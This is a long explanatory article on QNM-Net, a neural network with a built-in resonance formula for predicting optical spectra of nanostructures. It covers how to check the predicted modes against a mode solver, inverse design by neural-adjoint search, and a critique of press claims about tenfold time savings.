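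Surplus modes can also go unnoticed inside the band. Suppose the sampled frequencies are 1 terahertz apart and a mode with a decay rate of 0.01 terahertz lies halfway between two of them. At both frequencies it again changes the entries by only about 0.02, so it barely affects the S-MSE. Between them, the predicted spectrum has a sharp spike that may not exist in the real structure. Plotting predictions on a finer frequency grid would reveal such spikes, and a few new simulations would show whether they are real.

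Too many modes can also cause numerical problems. If two modes have the same frequency, radiative decay rate and port proportions, M has no inverse and the calculation fails. If these values are nearly the same, rounding errors grow.

With too few modes, the network has to merge neighbouring resonances or leave some out, and more training data won't help. Spare modes also help when one resonance leaves the band as another enters, because the network can move one mode out and another in without the jump in ω₁ that a single-mode network needs.

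Anyone repeating the work could choose the number of modes more systematically by fitting the formula to a sample of simulated spectra without a neural network, using 10, 15, 20 and 30 modes. Any remaining error would come from the formula and the fit, not from learning. The sample should include the most crowded spectra, since a few bad fits can be missed in an average. Benzaouia and colleagues used ten modes for their two-port surface and built an approximate background from four of them, so the number of modes has to allow for the background as well as the visible peaks.

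### A threefold saving and some missed resonances

The reference networks combined a DenseNet with ordinary fully connected layers that predicted S(ω) directly. Lilja and colleagues used the same DenseNet design in every network and varied only the width of the layers after it. QNM-Net needed about one third of the data to match the error of the best reference network.

A threefold saving is smaller than the tenfold saving for the slabs, but it can save much more computing time. If a reference network needs 60,000 cells, a threefold saving avoids 40,000 simulations, or about nine months of computing if each takes ten minutes and they run one after another. The tenfold saving avoided about 1,440 simulations, which would take ten days.

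The predictions were less accurate than for the slabs, with a typical S-MSE of 0.0024, so a predicted entry was off by about 0.05. Comparing the S-MSEs directly understates the gap between the two tests, because the metasurface's four ports spread the light over more entries. A network that predicted zero everywhere would have an S-MSE of 0.5 for a lossless slab, but at most 0.25 for the metasurface. As a fraction of those values, the typical S-MSE is about 0.04% for the slabs and at least 1% for the metasurface.

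In the example that the Chalmers team plotted, QNM-Net reproduced most of the resonances but missed a few weaker ones. The team believes the design space is so large that even tens of thousands of examples are too few for the network to learn every feature of the spectra. This is plausible, and the physics layer is unlikely to be the only cause, since the ordinary convolutional network that Gahlmann and Tassin trained in 2022 also had trouble with narrow resonances. That didn't matter for their work because they wanted cells for a lens, where the response should change little with frequency, but it would be a serious problem for an engineer designing a narrow filter.

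Other causes could also contribute to the missed resonances. As with the slabs, a narrow resonance has little effect on the S-MSE, and more widely spaced frequencies make it even easier to miss. Twenty modes may also be too few for some cells, since some of the modes are used to fit the background. Fitting the formula directly to the spectra with missed resonances would test this. If the fit reproduces them with 20 modes, the formula is flexible enough and the network has failed to learn them. Training on more cells would then test the team's explanation, which implies that the missing resonances should appear.

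### Why the saving was smaller

Physics seems to help less when the researcher knows less about the structure. The slab network had the slab's symmetry, lack of absorption and single mode built in, while the metasurface network had little more than the general formula. The output lengths are also consistent with this.

But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. The metasurface networks had to learn from pictures, and all of them used the same DenseNet to do so. If most of the difficulty lies in getting from pixels to useful features, a physics layer at the other end can't remove it, however much the researcher knows about the modes. The team also measured the saving in data differently. For the slabs, they compared how much data each network needed to reach an S-MSE of about 0.001, while for the metasurface the target was the error of the best reference network. Unless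 the errors of both kinds of network fall at the same rate as the data grow, the ratio between the amounts of data they need depends on the target.

A useful test would be to train the loose version of the physics layer, with C = −I and 20 modes with free port amplitudes, on the slab data. Only the prior knowledge would change, while the designs, simulations and target error would stay the same. If the saving dropped from tenfold to about threefold, the lost knowledge would be enough to explain the difference. If it stayed near tenfold, the difficulty of the free-form cells would be the more likely cause.

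## Checking whether the network has learned the physics

QNM-Net has a good deal of physics built in before training, so a prediction that obeys the laws doesn't show that the network has learned them. For the slabs, the Chalmers team supplied the resonance formula, energy conservation, modes that always decay, mirror symmetry and the choice of a single even mode. The network learns only how a slab's modes depend on its shape, such as how far the frequency drops when the sheet gets thicker.

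The network learns only from design numbers and the spectra that a solver calculated from them. It never receives the electric field, magnetic field or permittivity at any point, so it neither discovers nor solves Maxwell's equations. If someone had entered the wrong permittivity into the solver, the network would have learned the wrong material's resonances just as readily, and its predictions would have conserved energy just as well. The useful test is whether its predicted modes match those that Maxwell's equations give for the same structure.

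### Different modes behind nearly the same spectrum

A low S-MSE doesn't prove that the network has learned the physics. Lilja and colleagues expect the correct modes to give an error close to zero, but they warn that other parameters may do equally well and that training may not find the correct ones.

Some of this freedom is harmless. In a network with 20 modes, swapping the third and the seventh only changes their order in a list. But physically different modes can also produce almost the same curve. In the earlier example of a symmetric sheet with C = −I, a broad mode 300 terahertz from the middle of the band let through 67% of the light at one edge and 61% at the other. A mode twice as far away, with twice the decay rate, gives 66% and 62%. The S-MSE between the two spectra, phases included, is only 0.00009, less than half the typical error for the slabs. Training therefore has almost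 no basis for selecting one mode over the other, even though their frequencies differ by 300 terahertz.

Narrow resonances are much easier to distinguish from the background. In the slab network, the background angle α can only vary linearly across the band, so it can't reproduce the sharp change in the light's phase that a narrow mode causes. But a mode in the middle of the band with a decay rate of 100 terahertz changes the phase so gradually that a sloping background could match it to within about 0.001 radians.

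A wrong description can even fit the data best. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested 14 language models on finding the law behind a set of data. On a task about how gold captures neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max produced the best fit, but its law included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that the data don't contain. On a task about how refractive index varies with wavelength, GPT-5.5 recovered the full law but fit the data worse than the benchmark's reference did.

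### One hundred new slabs

To check the modes themselves, the Chalmers team used a mode solver, a full-wave simulation that searches for the complex frequencies at which a structure can resonate with no incoming light. The solver doesn't need S(ω), so it provides an independent way to calculate the quantities that QNM-Net infers from spectra.

Lilja and colleagues generated 100 new random slabs, used the network to predict the frequency and decay rate of each slab's mode, and compared them with the closest mode from the solver. Both quantities agreed to high precision. This is good evidence that the network learned the physics, because the training data contained no mode frequencies or decay rates. The network had to find them by making the formula reproduce the spectra.

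Taking the closest mode makes the comparison a little generous. This probably matters little for the slabs, where one resonance dominates, but it could matter a lot for a structure with many modes. If the real modes were 2 terahertz apart, a random guess would land only 0.5 terahertz from the nearest one on average.

The check also can't test anything the team fixed in advance, such as the even symmetry of the mode. Lilja and colleagues suggest that the network could have found this symmetry by itself if the designer had let it predict both port amplitudes. An even mode should then give amplitudes in the ratio (1, 1). This would be a nice experiment, since the symmetry would then count as learned.

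### Three metasurfaces

The team made the same kind of comparison for three free-form metasurfaces. Most of the predicted modes inside the sampled band were real. Predicted modes outside the band, or with very strong damping, didn't match the solver's modes. The network also didn't predict some real modes that couple only weakly to the ports.

One would expect this pattern from training on spectra, because many different combinations of broad modes could stand in for the missing background, and the exact position of a mode far outside the band hardly affects the error. These modes are better seen as fitting tools than as predictions about the structure.

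The weakly coupled modes have the opposite problem, because they exist but barely change S(ω). Suppose an even mode in a symmetric sheet loses energy to heat at a rate of 0.5 terahertz and radiates at 0.01 terahertz. Even at resonance, it changes the entries of S(ω) by no more than 0.02, which is less than the network's typical error of about 0.05 for metasurfaces. An engineer who only wants the spectrum can ignore such a mode, but it matters to someone who wants to place a light-emitting molecule inside the structure, because the molecule may excite it strongly.

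Three structures are too few, for a dataset of roughly 80,000, to establish how often an in-band mode is wrong. The comparison does suggest that a moderately damped mode inside the band is a candidate for a real one, and that the other modes shouldn't be interpreted physically. For the same reason, extending a predicted spectrum beyond the training frequencies would be unwise, even though the formula still returns numbers there.

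### Training on noisy data

Since QNM-Net needs relatively few examples, a laboratory might train it, or adjust a trained copy, on measured structures. Real data contain two kinds of error that the simulations lack. A manufactured slab never exactly matches its design dimensions, and the instrument adds random fluctuations to the spectrum. Lilja and colleagues imitated both in simulated data, using 160 training slabs, and compared QNM-Net with a standard network of 220,000 parameters.

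The researchers first added noise to the spectra. QNM-Net's predictions barely changed as the noise increased, while the standard network learned some of the random fluctuations as if they were part of the signal. The difference arises because QNM-Net's resonance formula has only five adjustable numbers to fit the 1,600 in each slab's spectrum, too few to reproduce most of the noise. In an ordinary least-squares fit, about 5/1,600 of the noise power, or 0.3%, would end up in the fitted curve, even if the network memorised every training slab.

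This protects only against random noise. If a spectrometer reads 0.1 terahertz too high, every resonance shifts by 0.1 terahertz. The formula can represent that shift, so the network will learn it.

Noise in the designs made both networks' predictions worse. The team added this noise by slightly altering the recorded dimensions of all the slabs before training, so each spectrum was paired with slightly wrong dimensions. QNM-Net predicted physically possible spectra but put the resonances in the wrong place, while the standard network predicted smoothed-out spectra with resonance shapes that no such slab could have.

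Oddly, the smoothed-out curves may get the better S-MSE. Suppose the noise makes it equally likely that a slab resonates at 189 or 191 terahertz, with a decay rate of 0.5 terahertz and a background that transmits everything. The network can predict a sharp resonance at one of these frequencies, or average the two spectra:

| Prediction | S-MSE if the mode is at 189 THz | S-MSE if it is at 191 THz | Average |
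|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp resonance at 189 THz | 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Average of the two spectra | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| No resonance at all | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

The average scores better by a factor of two, although it is wrong in both cases. It also breaks energy conservation. The slab absorbs no light, but at 189 terahertz the averaged values of S(ω) account for only 53% of the incoming light. A sharp resonance predicted at a frequency that is off by more than twice its decay rate scores worse than a curve with no resonance.

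So which network is better depends on the job. A misplaced resonance still has roughly the right shape, and a designer can correct its position with one simulation, but a blurred one doesn't show how sharp the real resonance is. However, 160 slabs are far too few for a standard network even without noise, so the test puts it at a disadvantage. Repeating the test with enough data for both networks would show how much of the blurring comes from the noise.

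### A network that receives no law

Planetary orbits provide a useful contrast, because there the researchers left the law out. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

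They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each example was a sequence of positions, and the network had to predict the next position. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

The team then tested how the network handled new tasks when given only a little data. They took copies of it and continued training them on small datasets, a step called fine-tuning. In one test, 100 copies each learned a different simple function of the planet's state, meaning its mass, relative position and relative velocity. If the network relied on Newton's mechanics, the copies should treat two planets in similar states alike. But they often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers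 for very different ones.

In another test, the copies had to predict the gravitational force. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a short formula that matched the predicted forces in each of five random samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the forces came from a simple predictor that received the true state, so the search wasn't at fault.

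Two groups followed this up in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so neighbouring positions began with unrelated codes. Training only partly repaired this. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates back out of the trained codes, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Gravity depends on 1/r², so the force is hard to calculate when the distance r is unreliable.

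They then trained transformers on ordinary, continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws need only two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With two past positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force from the network's internal values almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, this fell to about 0.9, but they could read off the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The second network seems to work more like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. It also made the more accurate long-range predictions, so choosing the network with the lowest error would have meant choosing the one without the force law.

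This setup was simpler than the original, with one fixed star and one time step. The restriction to two positions is also physics that the researchers supplied, although it is much weaker than the formula in QNM-Net.

The other reply is more critical. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted only a linear probe, a weighted sum of its internal values, to the force. They compared this with several alternatives on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits:

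| Method | Average error | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw inputs | 65% | 0.45 |
| Weighted sum of the unchanged network's internal values | 25% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 82% | 0.05 |

Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Internò and colleagues found that training on this narrow set weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance, which the force law depends on. In a separate test on simulated supernovae, fine-tuning instead overstated what a network had learned. It cut the error from 140% to 18% even though the network had never learned to predict the explosion properly, so the apparent knowledge came from the fine-tuning itself.

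That is a serious objection to the orbit result, but it doesn't prove that the transformer uses Newton's law. An average error of 25% is large for an exact law, and the formula the team extracted contained a 1/r² term plus an unexplained remainder. A probe also shows only that a quantity is available inside a network. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) makes this point with a control in which four of six untrained networks passed a threshold that the same researchers had previously used. Both sides may therefore be right, if the transformer contains information about the force but doesn't rely on it when learning a new task.

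QNM-Net avoids much of this dispute because the mode frequency is a labelled output that determines the spectrum, so nobody has to search the network's internal values for it. This requires the researcher to know the formula for the spectrum in advance. The researcher still has to check that the frequency is right, and can do so directly with a mode solver.

### A checking procedure

Someone who trains a network like QNM-Net and wants to use its modes, not just its spectra, could proceed as follows.

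1. **Choose new structures.** Keep them separate from the training and validation data. Include some with large spectral errors and some with crowded spectra, since a random sample may contain few of either.

2. **Train several copies.** Start each from different random weights and compare their modes. If the spectra agree but a mode moves from copy to copy, the data don't determine that mode. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies could share the same mistake.

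3. **Calculate the modes separately.** Wu and Lalanne describe a search that starts from three guesses near an expected mode. It drives the structure with a small source and moves towards the complex frequency at which the field would become infinite, usually arriving within ten steps. The network's prediction is a convenient first guess, but a search that starts there can't reveal modes that the network missed. Wu and Lalanne recommend a frequency sweep first when modes are close together, and a full mode solver when they overlap too much to tell apart.

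4. **Test the solver too.** A simulation surrounds the structure with an artificial layer that absorbs outgoing light. Strongly damped modes need a thicker or more absorbing layer, because their fields grow faster with distance. Repeat the calculation with a different layer and discard any mode that moves noticeably.

5. **Match the modes one to one.** Compare both frequency and decay rate, and never pair two predictions with the same real mode. Count false and missing modes as well as matches, and keep separate totals for modes inside the band, outside it and with strong damping. As a control, match each prediction to the modes of a different structure. If the agreement is nearly as good, the modes are simply so dense that almost any guess would find a partner.

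6. **Measure frequency errors against the decay rate.** An overall R² can be misleading here. If the frequencies of the test structures have a standard deviation of 10 terahertz, a typical error of 0.5 terahertz still gives an R² of 0.9975. For a mode with a decay rate of 0.05 terahertz, that error is ten times the decay rate, and the predicted resonance misses the real one completely.

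## Designing a device from the properties wanted

The forward problem is to predict what a given structure does to light. Inverse design is the reverse task of finding a structure that produces a desired effect.

The forward problem always has exactly one answer, because Maxwell's equations determine what light leaves a given structure. The inverse problem may have no answer or many. A mirror-symmetric sheet with one mode, for example, can absorb at most half of the light that arrives from one side, so no such sheet absorbs 80%. Shifting the pattern of a free-form cell leaves its spectrum unchanged, so many designs can give the same spectrum. A slab has five design numbers, but a mode's frequency and decay rate are only two targets, so if one slab meets both, many others usually do too. Any of them may be good enough. Finding the best design is harder, and Svärdsby notes that no current method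 guarantees it.

### Searching backwards through the network

Lilja and colleagues use the trained network to search for a design. The computer keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the design, the reverse of what it does during training. Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, tested this kind of search on several problems and named it neural adjoint.

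1. Choose a target frequency ω_t and decay rate γ_t.
2. Start from a neutral design. The Chalmers team set all five design numbers to zero. A slab of zero thickness wouldn't exist, so zero presumably stands for a typical value on a rescaled axis.
3. Run the network and calculate the mismatch, for instance J = (ω₁ − ω_t)² + (γ − γ_t)².
4. Pass the gradient of J back through the network to find ∂J/∂x, the effect of each design number x on the mismatch.
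5. Change each number a little in the direction that reduces J: x_new = x − η ∂J/∂x, where η sets the step size.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until J stops falling.
7. Check the final design with a full-wave simulation.

Suppose the network predicts 192 terahertz, the target is 190, and each extra nanometre of thickness lowers the frequency by 0.1 terahertz. For the frequency alone, the slope of J is 2 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.4 per nanometre, so the slab should be thicker. With η = 10, the first step adds 4 nanometres and lowers the prediction to 191.6 terahertz. Each later step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, leaving about 0.02 terahertz after 20 steps. A real search changes all five numbers at once, and their effects aren't linear. The Chalmers team used Adam, a standard algorithm that adapts the step size for each number.

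The Chalmers researchers designed five slabs, with target frequencies and decay rates that rose in equal steps from one slab to the next. Each search took a few hundred steps and less than a second. Full-wave simulations of the finished designs closely matched the predicted modes and reflectance curves. So a network trained only on spectra can be used to design a slab whose mode has a chosen frequency and decay rate.

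Five designs show that the procedure works, but they are too few to estimate how often it fails. The targets also lie on a single line, with a higher frequency always paired with faster decay. A harder test would choose frequencies and decay rates independently, including pairs that are rare in the training data, and count how many of the resulting slabs pass the simulation.

### Why a resonance is a convenient target

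To specify a slab's whole spectrum, a designer must choose 1,600 real numbers, many of which don't matter for the job, and probably no slab can produce a curve drawn by hand. Describing a mode takes only two numbers. For example, to reflect a band 1 terahertz wide around 190 terahertz, on a background that transmits everything, the designer specifies ω₁ = 190 terahertz and γ = 0.5 terahertz, because the reflectance falls to half its peak at a distance γ on either side of ω₁.

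The search is also easier. Suppose the target is that mode and the current slab has the same decay rate but resonates at 200 terahertz. Moving its resonance 1 terahertz closer reduces the S-MSE between the two spectra by only about 0.2%, because the narrow features still barely overlap, whereas the squared difference between the frequencies falls by 19%, from 100 to 81, which gives the search a much clearer direction.

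The curve also depends on the background. On a background with sin α = 0.6, the same mode reflects 64% of the light at its own frequency instead of 100%. A designer can add α to the mismatch, since QNM-Net also predicts it. For free-form metasurfaces, where some of the 20 predicted modes only help fit the background, the spectrum is probably the safer target.

### How a search exploits the network's errors

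The design with the best predicted performance tends to perform worse than predicted. Suppose 1,000 candidate gratings all send 90% of the light in the wanted direction, and the network's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The highest prediction will be about 93%, even though the predictions are right on average.

A gradient search can make this worse by moving the design towards the errors. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, show why with a short calculation. If y is the target, p is the network's prediction and Δ is the true value minus the prediction, the true squared mismatch is

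(p + Δ − y)² = (p − y)² + 2(p − y)Δ + Δ²

The search brings p − y to zero. The remaining mismatch, Δ², comes from the network's own error for that design, which the search never measures. In a test on fluid seeping through a porous material, a gradient search from random starting points ended with an error of 88%. The error was 2% when a second network kept the search close to realistic materials.

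Ren, Padilla and Malof found that searches often left the range of the training data, where the network was badly wrong but still predicted a close match. They added a penalty for each design number:

max(0, |x − μ| − R/2)

Here μ is the average of that number in the training data and R is its range. If the training slabs were 200 to 400 nanometres thick, with an average of 300, the penalty would be zero at 390 nanometres and 30 at 430. The penalty greatly improved the results, but it treats the network as equally reliable everywhere inside the range.

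A network can be accurate on ordinary test designs and still have this problem. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on components for millimetre-wave chips, calls it an "optimization illusion" when a search seems to reach its target but a simulation shows a large miss. The physics layer in QNM-Net prevents some illusions, such as a slab predicted to reflect 110% of the light, but the network can still put a mode at the wrong frequency, and the predicted curve would look normal.

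One full-wave simulation of the finished design shows the error. If the mode is 0.3 terahertz too high, the designer can aim 0.3 terahertz lower and search again, or add the simulated slab to the training data.

In *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems*, Dove and Waller (2026) look for such errors before design starts. While their network trains, a second program searches for structures where the network's predictions differ most from the simulator's and adds them to the training data. The network became much more accurate on difficult structures than one trained on random examples, although this took 8.28 million simulated examples, all two-dimensional. They then used it to design lenses and beam splitters up to 98 wavelengths wide. In simulation, these performed at least as well as designs made directly with the simulator, and the design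 searches were 1.29 to 26.5 times faster.

### Searching on the simulator or generating designs

Running the gradient search on the simulator itself avoids surrogate errors, but finding the gradient by changing each pixel of a 100-by-100 cell in turn would take 10,001 simulations per step. The adjoint method takes only two, as Schul, Mason and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems*. One simulation sends light through the structure as usual, and the other sends light backwards from the wanted output. The product of the two fields at a pixel then shows how changing the material there would affect the result.

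A search typically takes several hundred steps, one after another. At ten minutes per simulation, 300 steps take 100 hours, and each new target requires a new search. Searching with a simulator is still the better choice for one or a few designs, or for a type of structure that no trained network covers. Either kind of search can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, but a network is fast enough to search from many starting points. Ren, Padilla and Malof always generated 1,000 solutions, ranked them with the network and simulated only the best few.

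Another option is a network that takes the wanted properties and outputs a design directly. An ordinary network does this badly when several designs have the same properties. If holes with radii of 100 and 300 nanometres give the same spectrum, training on squared error favours a radius of 200, which may give a very different spectrum. Generative networks avoid this averaging by taking random numbers as an extra input, so the same request can produce different designs.

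Ren, Mahendra and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse deep learning methods and benchmarks for artificial electromagnetic material design*, compared nine methods on three optical problems. The neural-adjoint search had a clearer advantage on problems with more alternative solutions. On simpler problems, an ordinary direct network did better if the designer could simulate only a few candidates, while some generative networks improved as the number of candidates grew.

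Generative networks are most attractive when a device needs many different cells. Gahlmann, Wenger and Tassin (2026), in *Machine-learning-based inverse design of wide-band metasurfaces with interdependent unit cells*, used one to design a mask for a sensor that measures distortions in starlight. The mask has two regions, whose phases must differ by a quarter of a cycle across the whole frequency band, in opposite directions for the two polarisations. Only the difference matters, so the network can choose the individual phases. The network outputs a cell even when the requested response is impossible, and the team says such a cell is most likely a "hallucination", so these designs also need checking.

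The methods also work in combination. The review *Machine Learning to Foundation Models* (2026) describes DeepAdjoint, a system in which a network generates a metasurface design, a full-wave simulation checks it, and an adjoint search refines it. The checking and refinement don't depend on the network's accuracy.

### Lenses and links between quantum computers

Chalmers University of Technology names thinner, lighter lenses for cameras and glasses as one use of the group's research. An ordinary lens focuses light because its glass varies in thickness, which delays the waves by different amounts. A flat metasurface can produce the same delays with cells of different shapes. QNM-Net hasn't designed such a lens. The five slabs repeat a single pattern and affect all parts of a beam equally, whereas a lens needs many different cells that work together.

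The other use is in sending information between quantum computers at optical frequencies. Tassin's group is working with the Chalmers department that is building Sweden's first larger quantum computer. They are investigating whether photonic crystals that bend easily and reflect almost all light could help. The flexibility probably matters because a vibrating sheet can, in principle, transfer signals between light and the microwaves that many quantum computers use.

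This application is closer to the five slabs, which are also photonic crystals with a chosen resonance. But the slab network assumes that the material absorbs no light, so it can't predict how much light a real mirror would lose as heat. It also doesn't predict how the sheet bends or vibrates.

### From simulation to a fabricated device

The QNM-Net study used only simulations, so its five slabs have no manufacturing errors. If each nanometre of thickness again shifts the mode by 0.1 terahertz, a 5-nanometre error shifts it by 0.5 terahertz. For a mode with a decay rate γ of 0.5 terahertz on a transparent background, this shift reduces the reflectance at the target frequency from 100% to 50%.

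Schul and colleagues report that small manufacturing errors can noticeably degrade inverse-designed devices, and that the designs often contain details too fine for commercial factories. A common remedy is to optimise three versions of a structure together: the ideal one, one with too much material etched away and one with too little. With a surrogate model, evaluating the two extra versions adds almost no computing time. Lilja and colleagues suggest combining QNM-Net with such methods.

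They also suggest training on measured data, which would take manufacturing errors into account. A team co-led by a researcher at the Singapore university SUTD has already trained a different network on measured gratings, according to Asia Research News' *Teaching AI to design optical surfaces using real-world imperfections*.

In October 2026, the Chalmers group presented fabricated devices, but a different network had designed them. Lilja, Zangeneh Kamali and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning enables large-scale inverse design of free-form metasurfaces*, introduced EPIC-Net, which predicts the light field just above and below a surface instead of a list of modes. Apart from steps that encode and decode the field, it calculates

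E_out = [1 + IP + (IP)² + … + (IP)ᴺ] E_in

where P spreads the light sideways and I lets it interact with the pattern. Each additional factor IP represents one more encounter with the surface. The same calculation applies everywhere, so the team could train the network on patches 3.2 micrometres wide and use it on much larger surfaces. EPIC-Net also has rotation and reflection symmetry built in. In July, Lilja and Tassin (2026), in *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering*, had found that using symmetry cut the training data for simulated slabs about tenfold, without a resonance formula.

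Designing a free-form pattern by gradient requires pixels that can change gradually. The search therefore allows values between 0 (no material) and 1 (silicon), then pushes them towards the ends with the function

½ + tanh(β(ρ − ½)) / (2 tanh(β/2))

where ρ is the pixel's value after smoothing. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.61 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 20, so raising β during the search produces a pattern that a factory can etch. Penalties discourage lines and gaps narrower than 100 nanometres.

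The team made eight gratings that deflect light by between 7 and 75 degrees. In full-wave simulations, about 95% of the transmitted light went in the intended direction. EPIC-Net had predicted a few percent more, probably because the search favored designs whose performance the network overestimated. The measured values were around 5% below the simulated ones, probably because of manufacturing imperfections.

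They also made a hologram 1 millimetre wide, with 1.6 billion pixels. It was too large for the full-wave solver, so they could check the design only by building it. The measured image clearly resembled the target and showed most of its finer details, with some noise.

These devices show that the group's general approach can produce designs that still work once manufactured, but they don't test QNM-Net. EPIC-Net works at a single wavelength and can't accurately model strongly resonant structures, in which light interacts over long distances. QNM-Net is intended for those structures. Manufacturing the five slabs and measuring their resonances would test it directly.

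## Judging the tenfold saving and the news reports

The boldest claim in the coverage is the headline of Kowal's article in the Polish magazine CHIP, which said that the network learns faster than any scientist. Nobody compared it with a scientist. In the article, Kowal only remarks that even Albert Einstein needed time to acquire his knowledge, while this computer receives the laws of physics before it starts learning. A fair comparison is hard to imagine, because a physicist who studies optics for a year can then think about lenses, lasers and rainbows, while the slab network learns only how five numbers affect one resonance.

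Kowal also expects the approach to work wherever calculations require a lot of computation. That is too broad, because a physics layer needs a short formula that turns a few quantities into the answer. Such a formula exists for resonating structures but not for many other computationally demanding problems, such as turbulent airflow.

The researchers wrote the formula into the network, which learns only how a slab's shape determines its resonance. SciTechDaily's headline said the AI "learned" the laws of physics, and Chalmers University of Technology described the work as teaching. The text under SciTechDaily's headline is more accurate on this point, but it also says the AI no longer has to relearn the same relationships from scratch each time. For a new kind of structure, only the formula carries over. The weights normally start again from random values, and training them takes new simulations.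 The headline also promises quantum computing breakthroughs, though the study includes no quantum device.

General AI models come much closer to what these headlines describe. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write its own programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. One problem was to find the spacing of the flow patterns above a flat plate, and the expected solution involved setting up and running a fluid simulation. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the model's score was nearly 90% at first, and rose after it pointed out errors in the human solutions. QNM-Net only predicts spectra, thousands of times in a row and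 with very little computation. It can't read a question, choose a method or find a mistake in someone's derivation. The two kinds of AI don't really compete, since a general model could use a network like QNM-Net as a tool, or write the code to train one.

### An answer in a millisecond

News reports also repeated Lilja's remark that the trained network can examine "any structure at all", which is true only within the family of structures in its training data. 张 (2026) wrote in *数字“超级大脑”大幅提升光学材料筛选速度*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that the network predicts the properties of any nanostructure within milliseconds, and Kowal wrote much the same.

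The millisecond figure is believable, but it isn't due to the physics layer, because a standard network is about as fast once trained. The physics layer saves time earlier, when the researcher is generating the training data.

### From thirty days to three

According to Chalmers, generating the data now takes three days instead of thirty. Later reports extended the saving to other stages of the work. 张 wrote that the thirty and three days covered both data generation and training, and Kowal wrote that designing advanced optical components now takes as little as a tenth of the time. Lilja and colleagues measured a narrower saving, in the number of training examples a network needs to reach a given error. Each simulation still takes as long as before.

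The thirty-day figure is plausible. The 40,000 simulations take about 6,700 to 40,000 hours in total, so the supercomputer would have to run roughly 9 to 56 at once to finish in a month. With the same computing power, a tenth as many simulations, 4,000, would take three days.

But this calculation seems to combine numbers from two kinds of structure. The tenfold saving comes from the slabs, for which the team simulated 10,000 designs. The 40,000 figure matches neither dataset in the paper, but it matches the group's earlier set of free-form metasurfaces. The saving for those surfaces was only threefold, which the press release doesn't mention. A threefold saving would leave about 13,300 simulations, or ten days' work.

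If slab simulations take as long as the others, the same computer would need about 29 hours to run the 1,600 or so that a standard network requires, and about 3 hours to run QNM-Net's 160. The tenfold saving is equally impressive in both cases, but for the slabs it amounts to about a day rather than a month.

How much data a network needs also depends on what it has to predict. In *Label-Efficient Generative Inverse Design and Design-Rule Discovery in Freeform Topological Photonics* (2026), the network predicts one number for each free-form pattern, the width of its band gap (a range of frequencies that can't travel through the pattern). The average error was 3.2 thousandths of an electronvolt with 417 training simulations and 1.8 thousandths with 1,666. Each simulation takes about 4.3 minutes, so running the larger set one after another takes about five days. Neural networks in optics therefore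 don't normally need a month of simulations, and an engineer who needs only one property may not need a whole spectrum.

The saving is most useful when a project changes. Lilja says that adding something to the network can mean another month of simulations, and a researcher who can do this in three or ten days can try more ideas. The time to develop a finished device falls by much less. If a project takes a month of simulations and then two months of manufacturing and measurement, cutting the first month to three days shortens the project from 90 days to 63, or by 30%.

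### When a network repays its training data

Even a small training set is wasted effort if the network then answers too few questions. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, express the break-even point as a number of predictions:

N* = (γN + τ) / (1 − 1/S)

N is the number of training simulations. Each takes γ times as much computing time as a conventional calculation that is only as accurate as the network. Training the network takes τ times as much computing time as that conventional calculation, and the trained network is S times faster than it.

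A very large S barely matters by itself, because the denominator only rises from 0.9 at S = 10 to practically 1 at S = 600,000, the smallest ratio between ten minutes and a millisecond. The network therefore has to make at least γN + τ predictions before it saves anything. If γ is 1 or more, the number of predictions needed is always greater than the number of training simulations.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the point with the Fourier neural operator, a widely used surrogate for fluid flow. It made each prediction 440 times faster than the conventional solver. But generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours. The solver would have taken about 18 hours to make the 30,000 predictions in the original study, so the overall speedup was a factor of 1.5.

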